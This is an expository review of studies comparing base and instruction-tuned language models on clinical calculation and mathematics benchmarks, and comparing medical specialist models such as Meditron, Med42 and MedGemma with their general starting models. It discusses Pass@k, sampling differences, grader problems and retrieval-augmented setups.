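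## Base models compared with their instruction-tuned versions on clinical calculation and mathematics

A more direct way to test how instruction tuning affects a model's competence is to give a base model and its instruction-tuned version the same questions, with known answers. Munjal, Christophe and colleagues (2026), in *Do Instruction-Tuned Models Always Perform Better Than Base Models?*, did this with eight pairs of models, ranging from 600 million to a trillion weights. The base models did better in most of the comparisons on clinical calculation, and also in most of those on school mathematics when the prompt contained no worked examples. Munjal and colleagues conclude that the gains from instruction tuning are unstable and don't reliably carry over to a new field. However, they tested the base and instruction-tuned models under different conditions, which probably explains much of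 the gap.

### The four tests

The clinical test is *MedCalc-Bench* (Khandekar, Jin and colleagues, 2024), which has 1,047 questions based on 55 calculators popular with doctors. Each question comes with a patient note. The model has to recall the right formula, find the values in the note and do the arithmetic.

Suppose a note gives a heart rate of 75 beats a minute and a QT interval (a timing from the heart trace) of 400 milliseconds, and the question asks for the QT interval corrected by Bazett's formula. The formula divides the QT interval by the square root of the time between beats in seconds. Here that time is 0.8 seconds, so the answer is about 447 milliseconds. The benchmark accepts answers within 5%, or roughly 425 to 470.

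There are 667 equation questions like this one, though the 60 that ask for a date or length of time need an exact answer. The other 380 questions use rules that add up points, and their answers must also match exactly. The PERC rule, for instance, counts how many of eight warning signs of a blood clot in the lung a patient has, so its answer is a whole number from 0 to 8.

A low score on MedCalc-Bench often means that the model couldn't recall a formula, which doctors don't memorise either. In *MedCalc-Bench Doesn't Measure What You Think*, Krohn-Grimberghe (2026) put the right formula in the prompt, and the accuracy of GLM-4.6V, a mid-range model, rose from 51.9% to 81.5% with no training. Krohn-Grimberghe also found more than 20 errors in the benchmark's calculators, some of which made the answer key wrong. For example, a misspelled variable name meant that patients with liver disease got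 no points for it on one risk score.

The other three tests are mathematical. GSM8K has 1,319 word problems at primary or middle school level. Math-500 has 500 harder problems, and the model must write its answers in LaTeX, a code for typesetting formulas. Math-Perturb Hard has 279 problems of the same kind as Math-500, altered so that the familiar method no longer works.

### The results

All the scores are Pass@20, the share of questions for which at least one of 20 attempts was right. The table gives the MedCalc-Bench results for prompts without a worked example. The overall scores are from the study, and the percentages for equation and rule questions combine its scores for seven smaller categories.

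| Model | All: tuned | All: base | Equations: tuned | Equations: base | Rules: tuned | Rules: base |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 30.4 | 42.7 | 25 | 29 | 39 | 67 |
| SmolLM-3B | 39.3 | 61.9 | 36 | 62 | 45 | 62 |
| Llama3-3B | 28.9 | 62.1 | 24 | 62 | 37 | 62 |
| Qwen3-8B | 56.8 | 52.1 | 63 | 46 | 47 | 62 |
| Qwen3-14B | 60.2 | 70.1 | 66 | 72 | 51 | 66 |
| Llama3-70B | 44.9 | 51.7 | 49 | 51 | 38 | 53 |
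| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 65.8 | 63.0 | 70 | 67 | 58 | 55 |
| Kimi-K2 | 70.1 | 76.2 | 75 | 75 | 62 | 78 |

The base model scored higher than its instruction-tuned version in six of the eight pairs. The exceptions were Qwen3-8B and DeepSeek-V3.1, but their base versions also scored higher when the prompt included one worked example of the calculation. With an example, the base version of Llama3-70B scored 61.6% and the instruction-tuned version scored 42.5%.

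Llama3-70B and Kimi-K2 are the two largest models that scored lower after instruction tuning, and most of the difference is in the rule questions. On equations, Kimi-K2's two versions score the same, and Llama3-70B's are two points apart. If tuning had damaged the models' general ability to do clinical calculations, their equation scores should have fallen as well.

The mathematics results are more mixed.

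| Model | GSM8K, no examples: tuned | Base | GSM8K, eight examples: tuned | Base | Math-500: tuned | Base |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 84.8 | 86.5 | 85.8 | 83.3 | 78.0 | 75.0 |
| SmolLM-3B | 72.0 | 86.5 | 90.1 | 93.3 | 86.2 | 72.0 |
| Llama3-3B | 61.9 | 56.7 | 81.3 | 73.9 | 67.2 | 29.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 67.9 | 97.7 | 96.1 | 93.0 | 73.4 | 85.8 |
| Qwen3-14B | 67.0 | 97.7 | 97.4 | 96.2 | 78.0 | 88.8 |
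| Llama3-70B | 58.2 | 90.8 | 91.5 | 95.4 | 59.8 | 52.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 69.9 | 96.6 | 95.8 | 97.1 | 95.2 | 89.8 |
| Kimi-K2 | 67.6 | 98.9 | 95.8 | 97.9 | 94.2 | 93.8 |

Without examples in the prompt, the instruction-tuned versions of the five largest models score 27 to 33 points lower on GSM8K than their base versions. With eight worked examples, the base and tuned versions of each model differ by no more than eight points. On Math-500, the small models gain the most from tuning, and Llama3-3B more than doubles its score.

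### One right answer in twenty

Suppose a model has a probability p of answering a question correctly on one attempt. It then has a probability 1 − p of getting it wrong, and if the attempts are independent, a probability (1 − p)^k of getting it wrong k times in a row. The probability of at least one right answer is therefore

Pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

and the score for a whole test is the average of this over all the questions. The formula can rank two models in the opposite order from their first answers:

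| | Chance of being right on one attempt | First-answer accuracy | Pass@20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 15% on every question | 15% | 96% |
| Model B | 90% on half the questions, 0% on the rest | 45% | 50% |

Model A's Pass@20 is 1 − 0.85^20, or about 96%. Model B's is 50%, because it almost always gets half the questions right at least once in 20 attempts and never gets the others right. But a doctor who asks each model one question is three times as likely to get a right answer from Model B.

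Pass@k is useful when something, such as a set of tests for a computer program, can check every attempt. It can also show that a model can produce an answer it rarely gives. But without a checker, the user cannot pick out the one right answer in 20.

Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues (2025) point out in *Beyond Pass@k* that any model that occasionally gives the right answer will get a perfect score if it has enough attempts. In one of their tests, which had only 30 possible answers, a model with 7 billion weights reached 100% after 8,192 attempts. They propose counting the questions a model gets right in at least a set share of its attempts. If that share is 20%, Model A scores zero and Model B still scores 50%.

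Lucky guesses may explain some of the base models' lead on MedCalc-Bench. The base version of Qwen3-0.6B, the smallest model in the study, scored 93.3% on the "diagnosis" questions, ahead of every tuned model including Kimi-K2. But it scored 5% on date questions and 10% on drug dosages, so it is unlikely to be good at clinical calculation.

Lin, Wu and Sun (2025), in *Training LLMs for EHR-Based Reasoning Tasks via Reinforcement Learning*, found seven different answers in the benchmark's training questions on diagnosis and 21 in those on risk scores. A program picking at random from seven answers would score 1 − (6/7)^20, or 95%, at Pass@20. With 21 answers it would score 62%, close to the small base model's 65.8% on risk. This suggests that the model was mostly guessing small whole numbers, but Munjal and colleagues didn't test for guessing. The explanation also doesn't fit the "severity"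 questions, where the model scored only 48.8% even though Lin and colleagues again counted seven answers. Their count may be too low, since they had just 77 training questions on severity, and one of the calculators in that category can give totals above 100.

### Different sampling for base and tuned models

Munjal and colleagues used a different method to generate the answers for each group, so the two groups did not both make 20 varied attempts. Guessing therefore may not have helped them equally.

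The tuned models generated their answers by ordinary random sampling at a temperature of 0.05. Temperature controls how random the choice of each token is, and 0.05 is close to no randomness. This setting raises each token's probability to the twentieth power and rescales the results, so a token that was twice as probable as another becomes about a million times as probable. Many of a tuned model's 20 attempts must have been nearly identical, which brings its Pass@20 close to its first-answer accuracy.

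The base models used chain-of-thought decoding, a method from *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning without Prompting* (Wang and Zhou, 2024). The software starts a separate answer from each of the most probable first tokens, here 20, and then continues each answer with the most probable next token at every step. One of the paper's examples asks for the price of 16 glasses at $5 each when every second glass costs 60% of the price. The model's default answer was $60. The answer that started from the tenth most probable token calculated the price step by step and reached the correct total of $64.

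The method makes a large difference even when the model must give a single answer. In Wang and Zhou's tests on GSM8K, it raised the score of Google's large PaLM-2 base model from 34.8% to 63.2%, close to the instruction-tuned version's 67.8%. It also improved the tuned version, so a comparison that uses it only with base models favours them. Munjal and colleagues say they left identical sampling for future work.

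The two groups also answered in different formats. Base models could write freely, and a small helper model extracted the answer from the text. Tuned models had to put their reasoning and answer into JSON, a data format in which a misplaced bracket or quotation mark can make the output unreadable. Munjal and colleagues used software to repair some of these mistakes.

On GSM8K without examples, the tuned version of Qwen3-0.6B scored 84.8%, while the tuned Kimi-K2, a model more than a thousand times larger, scored 67.6%. Kimi-K2 is unlikely to be worse at school arithmetic, and its score rose to 95.8% with eight examples. Formatting problems would explain its lower score without them, since the examples probably showed the model what kind of output the test required.

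Khandekar and colleagues saw the same problem in a model without instruction tuning. Meditron, a 70-billion-parameter medical model, scored 0.4% on MedCalc-Bench when they asked it to reason step by step and 26.3% when they added one worked example. The example showed the model how to do the calculation as well as how to format its answer, so not all of the gain was due to format.

### Suspicious rows and unreliable graders

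Some of the base models' scores look like mistakes. SmolLM-3B and Llama3-3B come from different developers, yet their base versions have the same score in six of the seven MedCalc-Bench categories and differ by only two questions in the seventh. Both also lost more than 15 points when the prompt included a worked example, while the other six base models improved. The 3-billion-weight Llama base model also scored ten points higher than the 70-billion-weight one. Most likely, at least one of these rows contains another model's results. SmolLM-3B and Llama3-3B have the largest gaps between base and tuned versions in the MedCalc-Bench table, so the claim that small models lose the most from tuning is unreliable.

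In the test with one worked example, the base scores for Qwen3-0.6B are also duplicates, matching those for Qwen3-8B without an example. When the study tested the tuned models without asking them to reason step by step, Llama3-70B fell from 44.9% to 21.8%. The base scores reported for that test are identical to those from the step-by-step test. Munjal and colleagues probably ran the base models once and used the results twice, which makes the 30-point gap in the test without step-by-step reasoning hard to interpret.

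The Math-500 scores depend heavily on the software used to grade the answers. Munjal and colleagues found that one grader didn't treat two ways of typesetting ¼ as equal, and that both graders marked a plain "C" wrong when the answer key had "(C)" in a special text format. The base version of Qwen3-14B led the tuned one by 10.8 points with the first grader but by only 0.8 with the second. The base version of Qwen3-8B led by 12.4 points with the first grader and had no lead with the second.

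The small models' gains are more reliable. Tuning raised Llama3-3B's score by 38 points with one grader and 31 with the other, even though the sampling favoured the base model. Instruction tuning, or the other training that developers do along with it, evidently helps a small model a great deal with hard mathematics.

Munjal and colleagues also report that tuned models scored much lower on Math-Perturb than on Math-500, and take this as a sign that the models rely on memorised patterns. Kimi-K2, for example, scored 94.2% on Math-500 and 76.3% on Math-Perturb. But the paper gives no Math-Perturb scores for base models, and these may have been lower by just as much. The size of the drop also depends on the grader. For Qwen3-14B, it was 38 points with one grader and 16 with the other.

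### Accuracy and variety under equal sampling

Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, ran a fairer comparison on a single family. They tested 13 versions of the 7-billion-weight Olmo 3 and drew 16 answers to each question from every version with the same settings. On 500 GSM8K problems, the results were:

| Olmo 3 version | First-answer accuracy | At least one right in 16 |
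|---|---|---|
| Base | 56% | 94–97% |
| Instruct (answers directly) | 80% | 94–97% |
| Think (reasons first) | 93% | 94–97% |

The base model could solve nearly all the problems, but it got many of them wrong on any one attempt. Training made it far more reliable but hardly changed which problems it could solve. If Munjal and colleagues' tuned models behave similarly, comparing their near-identical answers with 20 varied ones from a base model would make the base model look better, even if it is worse on the first attempt.

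The same training made the answers much less varied. Karouzos and colleagues measured how much a model's answers to the same prompt differed in meaning, averaged over 15 tasks. The finished Think model kept 38% of the base model's variety, and the finished Instruct model kept 34%. In the Think model, whose training answers came from only two other models, supervised fine-tuning removed 62% of the base model's variety. In the Instruct model, whose training answers came from a wider range of sources, supervised fine-tuning removed 38% and preference training another 23%.

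Part of this loss of variety is harmless, because it comes from the models giving fewer wrong answers. On one set of programming problems, this accounted for more than 90% of the loss. On mathematics, however, about 60% of the loss remained when Karouzos and colleagues looked only at correct answers, so the models were also using fewer ways of reaching the right result.

Asking a model the same question again is less useful when its answers vary less. Taking the most common of 16 answers raised the base model's GSM8K accuracy by 24 points and the Think model's by 0.4. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, taking the most common answer made every model less accurate. A doctor who gets the same answer from a tuned model five times has therefore learned little about whether that answer is right.

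Long fine-tuning can also lower Pass@k. Dang, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models*, fine-tuned two small models on 30,000 worked mathematics problems and drew 100 answers to each test question at many points in the training. First-answer accuracy kept rising, but Pass@k for larger values of k peaked early and then fell. The models became more like Model B, almost always right on some questions and almost always wrong on others. Averaging the weights of an early version and a late one recovered nearly all of the lost Pass@k and also improved first-answer accuracy. In a larger model, with 7 billion weights and more general training data, Pass@k kept rising, but more slowly.

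So fine-tuning can make some correct answers too rare to appear in 20 attempts, and a user who can check answers may do better with a less heavily tuned model. But the GSM8K scores are strong evidence that tuning does not remove the ability to calculate. Adding eight examples to the prompt raised the tuned Llama3-70B's score from 58.2% to 91.5% without changing its weights, and so few examples are very unlikely to have taught it arithmetic.

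### Carrying an advantage into a new field

Munjal and colleagues' argument still supports a warning that gains in one subject may not transfer to another. The tuned Llama3-70B beat its base version on Math-500 with both graders, but had no such lead on clinical equations. A developer who sees that a tuned model is better at mathematics can't assume that it will be either better or worse at calculating kidney function. *Epidemiology of Large Language Models*, a 2025 benchmark study, tested knowledge of real-world statistics, another unfamiliar subject. In all six model families compared, the tuned version did as well as the base version or better, although every model did poorly.

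Training on clinical calculation may not carry over to new calculations. Lin and colleagues fine-tuned the instruction-tuned Llama3-3B on about 2,000 worked solutions, which raised its first-answer accuracy on MedCalc-Bench from 9.7% to 37.8%. Reinforcement learning then raised it to 52.0%. The gains were large on questions whose formulas had appeared in the training data. On new formulas, particularly those for risk and severity, the model did much worse and scored below o3-mini, a general reasoning model from OpenAI.

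## Medical and other specialist models compared with their starting models

Many developers have released specialist medical models made by training a general model further on medical text or questions. In careful comparisons, most specialists from 2023 and 2024 did no better than the models they came from, but MedGemma, which Google released in 2025, has outscored its general counterpart in tests by several separate teams. Google used more than ordinary instruction fine-tuning to make MedGemma, so its success is weak evidence of what instruction fine-tuning alone can do.

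### What a fair comparison requires

A specialist model's exam score depends on its starting model's ability as well as on the specialist training. Jeong, Mani and colleagues (2025) note in *The Limited Impact of Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models* that the general Llama 3 model with 8 billion weights outscored an older medical model with 70 billion on standard medical exams. A developer could therefore fine-tune Llama 3 without improving it and still report a model that beat earlier medical models. Comparing the specialist model with its own starting model avoids this problem, but three of the nine papers on medical models that Jeong and colleagues reviewed didn't make this comparison.

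Each model also needs a prompt that suits it, and small details can matter. On one set of clinical questions, the best prompt for the medical model Clinical-Camel put asterisks around the word "Question", while the best prompt for its starting model, Llama 2, put hash signs in front of it. Jeong and colleagues tried up to 110 combinations of layout and worked examples for each model, and kept whichever scored best on a separate set of questions. With these separate prompts, Clinical-Camel beat Llama 2 on none of 11 exam tests. When both models used the prompt chosen for Clinical-Camel, it beat Llama 2 on six.

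Small test sets make it easy to mistake luck for improvement. One of the clinical tests has 105 questions, so a two-point lead is about two questions. To allow for this, Jeong and colleagues drew 10,000 random sets of questions from each test, allowing repeats within a set, and calculated the gap between the two models on each set. They counted a win or a loss if the middle 95% of the gaps were all on the same side of zero, and a tie otherwise. None of the nine earlier papers had tested whether its results could be due to chance. Jeong and colleagues didn't adjust for the large number of comparisons, so some of their wins and losses are probably luck too.

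On exam questions asked without worked examples, the specialists beat their starting models in 74% of comparisons when neither precaution was taken, but in only 9% when both were.

Tuning a prompt requires a set of questions with known answers, which a doctor typing in a question doesn't have. The scores therefore show what each model can do with a good prompt, and a casual user may get different results.

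### Ten medical models

Jeong and colleagues compared ten medical language models with their starting models on 22 text datasets. Some consist of exam questions. The best known of these are MedQA, which has 1,273 test questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam, and MedMCQA, a larger collection from other medical exams. Eight datasets use clinical notes, from which the model has to decide, for instance, whether a patient has diabetes or what an abbreviation stands for.

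The table gives the results over all combinations of a specialist and a dataset.

| Questions | Conditions | Specialist better | Tie | Specialist worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exams | No worked examples | 9.0% | 56.2% | 34.8% |
| Exams | Three worked examples | 12.4% | 49.4% | 38.2% |
| Exams | Both models fine-tuned on the task | 53.8% | 46.2% | 0% |
| Clinical notes | No worked examples | 28.0% | 36.0% | 36.0% |
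| Clinical notes | Three worked examples | 26.7% | 16.7% | 56.7% |
| Clinical notes | Both models fine-tuned on the task | 6.7% | 90.7% | 2.7% |

With three worked examples in the prompt, the specialists did worse than their starting models in 17 of 30 comparisons on clinical notes, tied in 5 and did better in 8. This is the study's most quoted result, but it comes from only three of the eight datasets, because the notes in the other five were too long to leave room for examples. Two of the three test only the meaning of abbreviations.

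Many of the losses came from answers in the wrong format. The models answered in free text, and an answer counted only if it matched exactly one of the options. When Jeong and colleagues restricted the models to picking an answer letter, losses on exam questions fell from 34.8% to 14.6% without examples, and from 38.2% to 14.6% with three. BioMedGPT-LM, a medical model with 7 billion weights, had lost on all eight sets of clinical notes because it often refused to answer or wrote something irrelevant. When it had to pick a letter, it won on four of them. But the specialist models as a group still won no more than 17% of the comparisons on exam questions, so fixing the format mostly turned losses into ties.

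Jeong and colleagues then used LoRA to fine-tune both models in each pair on each dataset's training questions. After this, the specialists and their starting models performed almost equally on clinical notes. A hospital with labelled examples of its own task would have gained almost nothing by starting from one of these specialists.

On exam questions, the specialists never lost to their starting models after this extra training and won slightly more than half the time, but their accuracy was only 1.6 points higher on average. Their specialist training had probably added a little medical knowledge, which became visible once both models had learned how to answer. Specialists built from Llama 3 tended to win less often than those built from the older Llama 2. Jeong and colleagues point out that most of the specialists were trained on medical papers from PubMed, a public database, and that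 general models have often already trained on the same papers.

### Articles or prompt-response pairs

Jeong and colleagues describe all ten models as products of continued pre-training, but their training data differed. Four were trained on medical articles, in some cases with clinical guidelines. Four were trained largely on prompts and answers, such as exam questions, chats and flashcards. The developers of the other two, both called OpenBioLLM, didn't disclose their data.

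Three of the specialist models started from the same base model, Llama 2 with 70 billion weights, so they offer the cleanest comparison of the two kinds of material. The table shows how each performed on clinical notes compared with Llama 2.

| Specialist | Main training material | No examples (8 datasets) | Three examples (3 datasets) | After fine-tuning on the task (8 datasets) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
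| Meditron | Articles and guidelines | 0 wins, 2 ties, 6 losses | 1 win, 1 tie, 1 loss | 8 ties |
| Clinical-Camel | Chats, articles, exam questions | 7 wins, 1 tie | 1 tie, 2 losses | 8 ties |
| Med42, first version | Exam questions, chats, flashcards | 6 wins, 2 ties | 2 wins, 1 tie | 8 ties |

Without examples in the prompt, Clinical-Camel and Med42, which were trained on prompts and answers, did far better than Llama 2, while Meditron, which was trained on articles, did worse. Llama 2 was a base model and hadn't learned to answer questions reliably. Clinical-Camel and Med42 learned to do so from the prompt-response pairs, but Meditron got little practice from its articles.

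Three worked examples in the prompt also show a base model what kind of answer to give, and with them Clinical-Camel lost its entire advantage over Llama 2. Med42 kept its lead on two of the three datasets, so it may have learned more than how to answer. After fine-tuning on the task, however, all three specialists tied with Llama 2 in every comparison. Instruction fine-tuning had evidently taught the specialists mostly a way of answering, which Llama 2 could learn from a few examples or from fine-tuning on the task.

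The two later Med42 models fit this explanation. They started from versions of Llama 3 that already followed instructions, so they had less to learn about answering. Without examples, they had four wins, nine ties and three losses on clinical notes.

An earlier study, *Biomedical Large Languages Models Seem Not to Be Superior to Generalist Models* (Dorfner, Dada and colleagues, 2024), reached a similar conclusion about specialist models in general. From two medical journals, it took case puzzles that the specialist models had probably not seen in training. On 347 cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the smaller OpenBioLLM scored 30.0% and the instruction-tuned Llama 3 of the same size scored 64.3%. The larger OpenBioLLM scored about the same as its Llama counterpart (74.1% and 74.6%).

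This comparison was less strict. According to Jeong and colleagues, the smaller OpenBioLLM started from the base version of Llama 3, so the 34-point gap also includes the benefit of Meta's own instruction training. The 7-billion-weight Meditron got 4.9% of the same multiple-choice cases right, well below chance, so it must often have failed to produce a usable answer. Dorfner and colleagues also suggest that specialist models with only supervised fine-tuning lost less than the others, but they include the smaller OpenBioLLM in that group, and it had one of the largest deficits.

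### MedGemma and other newer specialists

Warner, Grandhi and colleagues (2026), in *Medmarks*, tested 61 models on 30 medical benchmarks and found that specialists generally do better than their general counterparts. They left out older specialists as severely outdated, so none of their six specialists was among the ten tested by Jeong and colleagues, who reached the opposite conclusion.

The paper ranks models by a weighted mean win rate. This is roughly how often a model beats the others in the study, averaged over the benchmarks, with some benchmarks counting for more. The table gives the rates on the 19 benchmarks whose answers a program can check. Where the paper's text and its table of notable models disagree, the figure from the paper's table is in brackets.

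| General model | Win rate | Specialist | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.321 | MedGemma 4B | 0.378 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.321 | MedGemma 4B 1.5 | 0.376 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.461 | MedGemma 27B | 0.502 |
| Ling Flash 2.0 | 0.517 (0.487) | AntAngelMed 100B | 0.552 (0.489) |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 0.500 | Baichuan-M2 | 0.552 (0.558) |
| Qwen3 235B Thinking | 0.603 | Baichuan-M3 | 0.598 |

MedGemma 4B's win rate rose from 0.321 to 0.378, which means it beat other models more often but does not show how many more questions it answered correctly. The win rates would also change if the study included different models. The best model, Gemini 3 Pro, reached 0.663, and models in the smallest size class averaged 0.373.

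The gains are clearest for MedGemma. AntAngelMed's improvement over Ling Flash is 0.035 in the text but 0.002 in the table, so it is weak evidence of a gain. Baichuan-M2 reasons at length before answering and its starting model doesn't, so it is hard to attribute the improvement to medical training. Baichuan-M3 did slightly worse than its starting model on checkable questions but better on open-ended tasks, where AI judges gave it a win rate of 0.568 against 0.516.

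Warner and colleagues used one prompt for each benchmark and didn't test these differences for significance, so their comparison is less rigorous than the one by Jeong and colleagues. But it was fairer to specialist models in one respect, because they accepted either the letter or the text of the right option. They had noticed that medical models were especially likely to ignore formatting instructions.

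### How Google trained MedGemma

The *MedGemma Technical Report* (2025) describes how the two model sizes were trained differently. The 4-billion-parameter model had continued pre-training on a mixture that was 10% medical images, followed by post-training. The text-only 27-billion-parameter model was trained on medical data only in post-training. Post-training consisted of distillation and reinforcement learning.

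In distillation, a student model learns from the probabilities that a larger teacher model gives to many possible next tokens. At each position in the text, the loss is

loss = − Σ q(token) × log p(token)

where q is the teacher's probability for a token, p is the student's, and the sum runs over possible next tokens. The *MedGemma 1.5 Technical Report* (2026) explains that Google doesn't use the whole vocabulary but samples 256 tokens at each position, favouring those that the teacher considers likely.

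Suppose the next word in the advice for the patient on warfarin should be "paracetamol". Ordinary instruction fine-tuning would penalise "acetaminophen", although it is the same drug. A teacher model might give "paracetamol" a probability of 0.6 and "acetaminophen" 0.3, and a student model trained on those probabilities would learn that both are good answers. Each training example therefore gives the student more information from the teacher than a single written answer would.

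Google post-trained MedGemma with the same recipe as Gemma 3 but added medical text to the distillation. The medical data it added to reinforcement learning was images with accompanying text, so the 27-billion-weight text model probably owes its medical gains mainly to distillation. This model also seems to have learned medicine during its general post-training, whereas most other specialist models received their specialist training afterwards. If so, the released Gemma 3 is more like a sibling of MedGemma 27B than the model it started from. Learning medicine and general assistance together may also have helped MedGemma keep its general skills, though the comparisons don't test this.

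Version 1.5 of the smaller MedGemma was trained with additional teacher models for CT scans, MRI scans and tissue slides. Its win rate on the text-only benchmarks was about the same as the first version's, which is unsurprising because much of the new material was images.

### Specialist training or supplied documents

Instead of fine-tuning a general model, a developer could supply it with relevant documents alongside each question. Three studies from 2026 tested specialist and general models with and without such documents.

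*Domain Fine-Tuning vs. Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medical Multiple-Choice Question Answering* (Buskila, 2026) tested the 4-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 3 and MedGemma on MedQA questions. The retrieved documents were up to three passages from the explanations that accompany MedMCQA questions.

*MedMeta* (Ha, Favre and Portet, 2026) tested the 27-billion-weight versions on writing the conclusions of 81 meta-analyses, which are papers that pool the results of earlier studies. For each meta-analysis, the models worked either from the title alone or with summaries of all the studies it pooled. Three AI judges scored the conclusions from 0 to 5.

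*HealthContradict* (Zhang, Bornet and colleagues, 2026) tests models on yes-or-no questions, such as whether coffee can help people lose weight. It has 920 cases built from 81 questions. Each case has one document that supports the right answer and one that supports the wrong answer. The table gives results for the document that supports the right answer.

| Study | General model | Specialist | General model with documents | Specialist with documents |
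|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buskila: exam questions | 46.4% | 53.3% | 47.3% | 51.4% |
| Ha and colleagues: conclusions, out of 5 | 1.77 | 2.17 | 2.58 | 2.72 |
| Zhang and colleagues: Llama 3.1 8B and Meditron3-8B | 77.9% | 82.4% | 70.0% | 91.1% |
| Zhang and colleagues: Qwen2.5-7B and Meditron3-Qwen2.5-7B | 83.3% | 83.8% | 76.7% | 87.6% |

Specialist training improved results on the exam questions, but providing documents did not. Without documents, MedGemma correctly answered 231 questions that Gemma got wrong, while Gemma correctly answered 144 that MedGemma got wrong, a difference far too large to be chance. Adding documents corrected 156 of Gemma's wrong answers but made 145 of its right answers wrong. For MedGemma, it corrected 124 and made 148 wrong.

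Exam questions usually describe a patient and ask for a diagnosis or the next step, and a passage explaining the answer to a different question may not help. A model with only 4 billion weights may also struggle to work through three passages and a difficult case together. Buskila tested one collection of documents and one pair of small models, so the result doesn't show that retrieval is useless for medical questions in general.

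Documents made a bigger difference to the conclusions of meta-analyses, raising Gemma's score by 0.81 and MedGemma's by 0.54. MedGemma's lead shrank from 0.40 to 0.14, which narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.054). Nine people with training in pharmacy, biology or a related field also scored conclusions from 20 of the meta-analyses. They gave MedGemma a lead of 0.43 without documents, but with so few cases, even that lead could have been due to chance.

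The two studies are compatible because their tasks require different skills. An exam candidate has to recall medical facts and apply them to a patient, and the passages in Buskila's test may not have been relevant. Someone writing the conclusion of a meta-analysis mainly has to summarise the evidence. Ha and colleagues also kept only those meta-analyses whose conclusions an AI model had classified as inferable from the summaries. This made the summaries almost certain to help and left less for a specialist model's own knowledge to add.

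In practice, a retrieval system has to find the right studies first. When Ha and colleagues had the system search 25,000 summaries and return five for each query, MedGemma scored 2.68 and Gemma 2.37. This 0.31 lead is more than twice as large as when the models had exactly the right sources. Ha and colleagues don't report whether it is significant, but it suggests that medical knowledge can still help when the documents are incomplete.

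In a study by Zhang and colleagues, giving the models a document that supported the right answer increased the specialists' advantage. Meditron3-8B's lead over Llama 3.1 grew from 4.5 points to 21.1. Zhang and colleagues conclude that specialists are better at using correct information, but the general models' results look odd because both did worse with such a document than with none. The right answer was "no" in 73.5% of cases, so always answering "no" would have scored higher than Llama's 70.0%.

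The documents averaged more than 2,300 words and came after the question, so the general models may have lost track of the question. In that case, some of the specialists' advantage came from being better able to keep to the question through a long document. The specialists' MedQA scores did not reflect this advantage. The Qwen-based specialist scored 2.7 points below its starting model on MedQA but 10.9 points above it when both had the right document.

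Specialist training didn't reliably protect models from bad documents. When given the wrong document, Meditron3-8B scored 60.8% and Llama 37.8%, but the Qwen-based specialist scored 41.5%, well below its starting model's 54.7%. When Ha and colleagues reversed the claims in all the study summaries, both Gemma and MedGemma drew false conclusions from them that scored about 1 out of 5. A hospital that supplies documents to a specialist model still has to make sure they are correct.

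### Specialists and larger general models

Someone choosing a model for a clinic can also consider a larger or newer general model, which may do better than either a specialist model or its starting model. Cardenal-Antolin, Fellay and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking large language models for HIV medical decision support*, tested several of these options on 63 open-ended questions. GPT-4o scored five answers to each question from 0 to 5.

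| Model | Type | Comprehension | Reasoning | Knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | General | 3.63 | 3.51 | 3.94 |
| MedGemma 27B | Medical | 3.96 | 3.87 | 4.38 |
| Med42-v2 70B | Medical | 3.61 | 3.45 | 3.90 |
| Meditron 3 70B | Medical | 3.63 | 3.40 | 3.90 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | General | 3.89 | 3.68 | 4.21 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | General | 4.08 | 3.98 | 4.43 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | General | 4.12 | 4.03 | 4.49 |

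MedGemma did better than Gemma on all three measures. It also beat Llama 3.3, a general model more than twice its size, and scored close to the two proprietary models. The other two specialist models scored below Llama 3.3.

The medical models' lower scores don't show that medical training harmed them. Med42-v2 was built on the older Llama 3, whereas Llama 3.3 includes Meta's later improvements. Med42-v2 also lost points because it sometimes gave no answer. Cardenal-Antolin and colleagues warn against concluding from such comparisons that medical fine-tuning doesn't work, and recommend comparing models from the same family, such as Gemma and MedGemma.

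MedGemma's scores fell slightly when it was given excerpts from HIV treatment guidelines. The excerpts often didn't contain the answer, and the model sometimes discussed them instead of the question. Even after the researchers removed questions that the models had said the guidelines didn't cover, the excerpts helped MedGemma in only one of the three question categories compared.

General reasoning training may sometimes help more than specialisation, judging by the figures from Warner and colleagues. Qwen3 4B Thinking, a general model that reasons before it answers, had a win rate of 0.483, compared with 0.378 for MedGemma 4B, which is about the same size, and 0.461 for the much larger 27-billion-weight Gemma 3. The 14-billion-weight version of Qwen3 Thinking reached 0.544 and beat MedGemma 27B. The Qwen and Gemma models come from different developers and differ in more than reasoning, but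 a clinic could have gained more by replacing Gemma with Qwen3 Thinking than with MedGemma.

### Law and finance

It is much less clear whether specialist training helps in law or finance. *ContractEval* (2025) tested 19 models on finding 41 kinds of risky clause in commercial contracts, and found that open models made more mistakes than proprietary ones. But it set out to test whether a firm could keep its documents private by using an open model, not whether legal training improves a model.

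Jeong and colleagues mention work from 2021 in which further pre-training on legal text helped a model predict court judgments. That work predates modern chat models, so it is a poor guide to what a law firm would gain today. Zeng and Huang's specialist statistics model is a closer parallel, and its small gain over its starting model could have been due to chance.

The medical results may not carry over to finance or law. General models have already been trained on much of the public medical research, so further medical training has less to add. A bank's internal rules or a law firm's past contracts aren't on the internet, so training on them could add more. Even so, training could help less than looking the documents up, since a lawyer usually has the contract to hand.

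### Why the results differ

The simplest explanation for the conflict is that the studies tested different generations of models. Ray, Kashyap and colleagues (2026), in *Do Clinical Question Answering Systems Really Need Specialised Medical Fine Tuning?*, call the belief that specialists are inherently better a "specialisation fallacy". Their examples of specialists include BioBERT and BioGPT, which are even older than the specialists Jeong and colleagues tested. MedGemma shows that a specialist can be better, at least when its developer has a strong teacher model and the recipe for the general model's post-training. Small research teams had neither, and often trained on public papers already in the general model's training data.

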